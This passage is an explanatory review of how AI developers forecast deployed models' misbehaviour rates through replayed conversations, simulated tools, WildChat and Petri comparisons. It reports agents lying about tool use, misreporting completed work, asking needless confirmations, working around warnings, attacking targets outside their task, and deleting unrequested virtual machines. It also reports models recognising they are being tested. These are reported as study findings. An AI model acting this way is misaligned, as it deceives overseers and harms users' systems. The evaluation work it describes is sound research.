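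The table shows some GPT-5.4 results as failures per 100,000 responses. Calculator hacking means using a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting it as a web search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
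| Misreporting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. But it predicted that calculator hacking would fall, and the rate instead more than tripled, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

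The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published forecast and actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives about 0.87.

The researchers had registered the prediction that the simulation would beat this assumption of unchanged rates, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. Three kinds largely decided the average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and its poor forecast for calculator hacking pulled its average below that of the unchanged-rates assumption.

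The simulation was closer than the unchanged-rate assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting the kinds that did change also guarantees that the unchanged-rate forecast was wrong for all of them. The simulation is therefore better at warning of a change than at giving a more accurate rate for every kind of misbehaviour.

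### The comparison with difficult prompts

The researchers also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its published safety tests. These prompts cover nine of the 20 kinds, and all nine are disallowed content. Over the three releases, 13 of the rates for these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven.

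A model can get worse on the hardest requests while improving on the ordinary ones that make up most of its traffic. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses in deployment, and the simulation also showed a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3. But the failure rate on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in nine out of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven out of ten, a much smaller gap.

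To get rates from the difficult prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour to the results of the three earlier models:

$$\log(\text{actual rate}) = \alpha \log(\text{failure rate on difficult prompts}) + \beta$$

They then used GPT-5.4's score on the prompts to forecast its actual rate. The simulation was more accurate for six of the nine kinds. On non-violent wrongdoing, for example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts, so the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4. The researchers corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the overall comparison as confirmed.

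The difficult prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, so the study doesn't directly test generated scenarios. It compares a random sample of real messages with one selected for difficulty. Since both samples are real, unrealistic wording can't explain why models did worse on the difficult prompts. That selection probably explains much of the difference.

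Evaluators often choose generated scenarios for difficulty too, and those scenarios may also have the wrong wording, the wrong topics or a simulated user who is too helpful. They may therefore forecast worse than OpenAI's difficult prompts, though a broad generated set could do better, for example by including extremism scenarios that some models fail. A developer could test this directly by running the same generated suite on three released models, fitting the same kind of line, and forecasting the fourth model's behaviour in deployment. The forecasts would be rough, because each line would have only three points.

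### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Let $F$ be the forecast made from GPT-5.2's conversations, $S$ the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from its own conversations again, and $A$ the actual rate. Then

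$$\frac{F}{A} = \frac{S}{A} \times \frac{F}{S}$$

The users' messages in $S$ and $A$ come from the same model's traffic, so $S/A$ measures the error from the simulated conditions. $F/S$ measures the error from using older conversations. For example, if $F = 2$, $S = 4$ and $A = 20$, the forecast is too low by a factor of ten, with a factor of five from the simulated conditions and a factor of two from the older conversations.

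The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. If the conditions had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate responses and the software that runs ChatGPT.

Every message in the simulation was one that a person had sent, but the simulated surroundings were enough to make a forecast wrong by a factor of 21. A generated test has to invent the messages as well, so errors can come from both the messages and the surroundings.

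The comparison also does not account for errors by the judge. The same judge labelled the simulated and the real responses, so if it missed half of all fabricated facts, it would halve both measured rates and the forecast would still look accurate. OpenAI's judges also labelled responses from OpenAI's own models throughout. The study therefore tests whether the simulation predicts the rates OpenAI's judge will measure after release, and the true rates could be different.

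OpenAI has continued to use the method, though the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls it "still experimental" and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that OpenAI couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had since changed too much. OpenAI did simulate GPT-5.5 again on that model's own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. This rerun tests the simulated conditions but not the forecast, so the GPT-5.4 results are still the main blind test of the method.

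### Simulated tool responses

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each can depend on files or web pages that have since changed. An evaluator could let the new model use the live systems, but the model might then cause the kind of harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

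Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 for the last turn of each session, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with help from four sources:

- The original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a failed connection.
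- The code as it stood at the time. The simulator can run a command on a copy and return the real output.
- A database of past tool calls and their results, which shows what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- Network services that the simulator can read but not change.

Together, these sources raised the realism win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. This rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model mistook the simulated turn for the real one. Each source helped on its own, and their gains seemed to be additive.

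The original session is less useful when the new model makes a call that has no match in the records. The researchers also revised the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the result may be worse with a judge they hadn't used for tuning. Later figures are slightly lower. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the simulated version won 42% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, was the judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% with the same judge.

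Generated audits usually have far less source material. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions, but the auditor had only the user's first message and had to make up the rest. The judge still usually identified the recreation, even though each comparison ended before the user's second message. The judges and target models were different, but the contrast suggests that real records contribute a lot to making simulated tools convincing.

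Realistic tool responses are useful only if they lead to realistic behaviour, and there is some evidence that they do. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions and says the rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also showed more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. It considers these results a guide to its internal use, which may differ from how customers use the agent.

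The simulation of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model as of September 2026, covered 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so Astra's own habits may explain part of the difference. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is stronger support for the comparison between the two models than for the absolute rates.

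### WildChat in place of private logs

Sheahan and Carroll tested whether outsiders could get similar forecasts from WildChat, the public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write a new final response to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The loss of accuracy with WildChat is modest, given that its data was two to three years out of date. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, yet it did so on the WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in deployment. Old conversations can therefore expose failures that appear only in later models.

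Individual forecasts can still be far off. In a wider comparison that also included GPT-5 and an older model, o3, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If the actual rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast of 1 or 100 would be within that range. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65.

WildChat was also only moderately useful for comparing OpenAI's models with one another. For a given kind of misbehaviour, it identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So it can show roughly which failures are common, but often not whether the latest model has improved on a particular one.

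The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that mainly affect agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this, because Sheahan and Carroll elsewhere report an average error of only 3.6 for eight kinds that include all six. In any case, WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, so little in it would bring these failures out.

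Outsiders also lack the private reasoning that OpenAI's judge can read. When the judge couldn't read it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

### Rankings from WildChat and Petri

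Sheahan and Carroll also compared real and generated cases more directly. They had 15 models from four companies each respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each response contained anything misaligned. They compared the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, which they took from a chart that Jan Leike published in January 2026. Eleven of the 15 models appeared in the chart. Some of the chart's points had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred which models they were from the release dates.

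The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models, as they would if one model moved two places and the rest kept their order. Such close agreement is surprising because Petri's auditor steers long conversations towards deception, sabotage and other serious misbehaviour, while most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. WildChat results may reflect a general tendency to behave safely that also holds when the stakes are high, in which case evaluators could learn something about dangerous situations from ordinary conversations. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores depend largely on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, making things up or handling uncertainty badly. The two methods would then agree because both measure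 general quality, and evaluators could learn little from either about rare, serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

The age of the models may also contribute to the agreement between the rankings. Both sets of scores showed a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on any reasonable test, two tests can produce nearly the same ranking even if they measure different things. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative. So would ranking models separately on each of Petri's scales, since agreement on sabotage would mean more than agreement on an average of all the scales.

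The choice of judge could also have affected the WildChat ranking. GPT-5.4 assessed other OpenAI models alongside competitors' models, and OpenAI's models share policies and safety training. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that this may amount to "marking its own homework". They repeated the test with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preferences, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

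### Why matching ranks don't establish matching rates

In this hypothetical example, the two rankings agree perfectly, but the failure rates don't:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate in real use | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Failure rate on generated cases | 20% | 60% | 65% |

The generated rates are 40, 60 and 32.5 times the real ones, so no single correction would fix all three. The generated test also misrepresents the size of the differences between models. Replacing model B with model C would double the number of failures in real use, but it raises the generated rate by only five points. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the real failure rates in the first row, and a correlation of 1 between the rows doesn't provide them.

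The GPT-6 Astra system card describes tests that rank two models in the same order but give them very different scores. In one of OpenAI's purpose-built tests, an agent that meets a warning or a denied request fails if it looks for a way around it. Another gives an agent an extremely hard hacking exercise and plants an easier target outside it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
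| Works around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra fails less often than Sol in every row, but the reduction ranges from about half of the failures to all of them. The rows measure different behaviours, so their failure rates shouldn't match. But someone who saw only the purpose-built tests might expect Sol to misbehave in most of its work, or Astra never to attack a system outside its task.

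The second conclusion would be wrong, at least in simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in a different hacking exercise. Language models simulated all the tools, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, a roughly thirtyfold drop. To forecast behaviour in deployment from either figure, an evaluator would need to know how often real operators spell out such limits.

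Astra also often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these runs are weak evidence about what it would do with real targets. But the Institute notes that models from other companies have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking similar actions.

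### Generated tests and real incidents

Evaluators could also test whether a generated suite predicts behaviour in deployment by comparing its results with incidents there. Instead, they often build tests from incidents that have already happened. The Institute designed its exercise after models had attacked real open-source projects, and OpenAI built the test with the planted target after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Such tests can check whether a later model repeats a known failure, but they can't show that generated tests would have revealed the failure in advance, because the designers already knew what to look for.

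To test prediction fairly, researchers would need to freeze the suite before release, record the failures it found, and compare them with incidents that people discovered by other means. They would need to count both the failures the suite missed and those it found that had not occurred in use. The second group is harder to interpret, because a failure that hasn't happened yet may only be rare.

Real incidents can show that a kind of scenario isn't far-fetched. In one case from its monitoring of employees' work, OpenAI describes a user who allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the work running on them. It later reported that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. This closely resembles the test scenario in which a coding agent deletes the only copy of some login details. However, one incident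 doesn't show how often such scenarios arise in practice.

Independent replication of deployment simulation would also help, because OpenAI chose the categories, built the judge, ran the simulation and developed the models. Outsiders can rerun the WildChat half of the experiment, but they can't check the results against private logs. Williams and colleagues encourage other AI companies to test public data against their own traffic. Those tests would also show whether WildChat, whose conversations all came from users of OpenAI's models, works as well for other companies' models.

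### Failures that replay cannot reach

Replay can reveal only failures that past conversations trigger. OpenAI says that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably go unseen, yet a product with a hundred million conversations a week would produce about ten such failures a week.

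The method also regenerates only one response at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. That supports using single responses for the 20 kinds of behaviour they track, most of which can occur in one answer, but it may not hold for harms that build up gradually, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI tests for these harms with simulated users, because real users' recorded replies don't fit once the conversation changes, and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic.

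Old conversations also don't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had. Suppose the shop's assistant can only explain the refund policy, but the next version will be able to issue refunds. The logs include many customers who ask for refunds, but none who have learned that a certain story gets them one, and no case in which the assistant refunds the same order twice. The shop has to invent these situations before launch, and a language model can generate many of them with little effort. After a few weeks of real use, the shop can replay the new conversations with the next version of the assistant and see which of the invented situations customers create.
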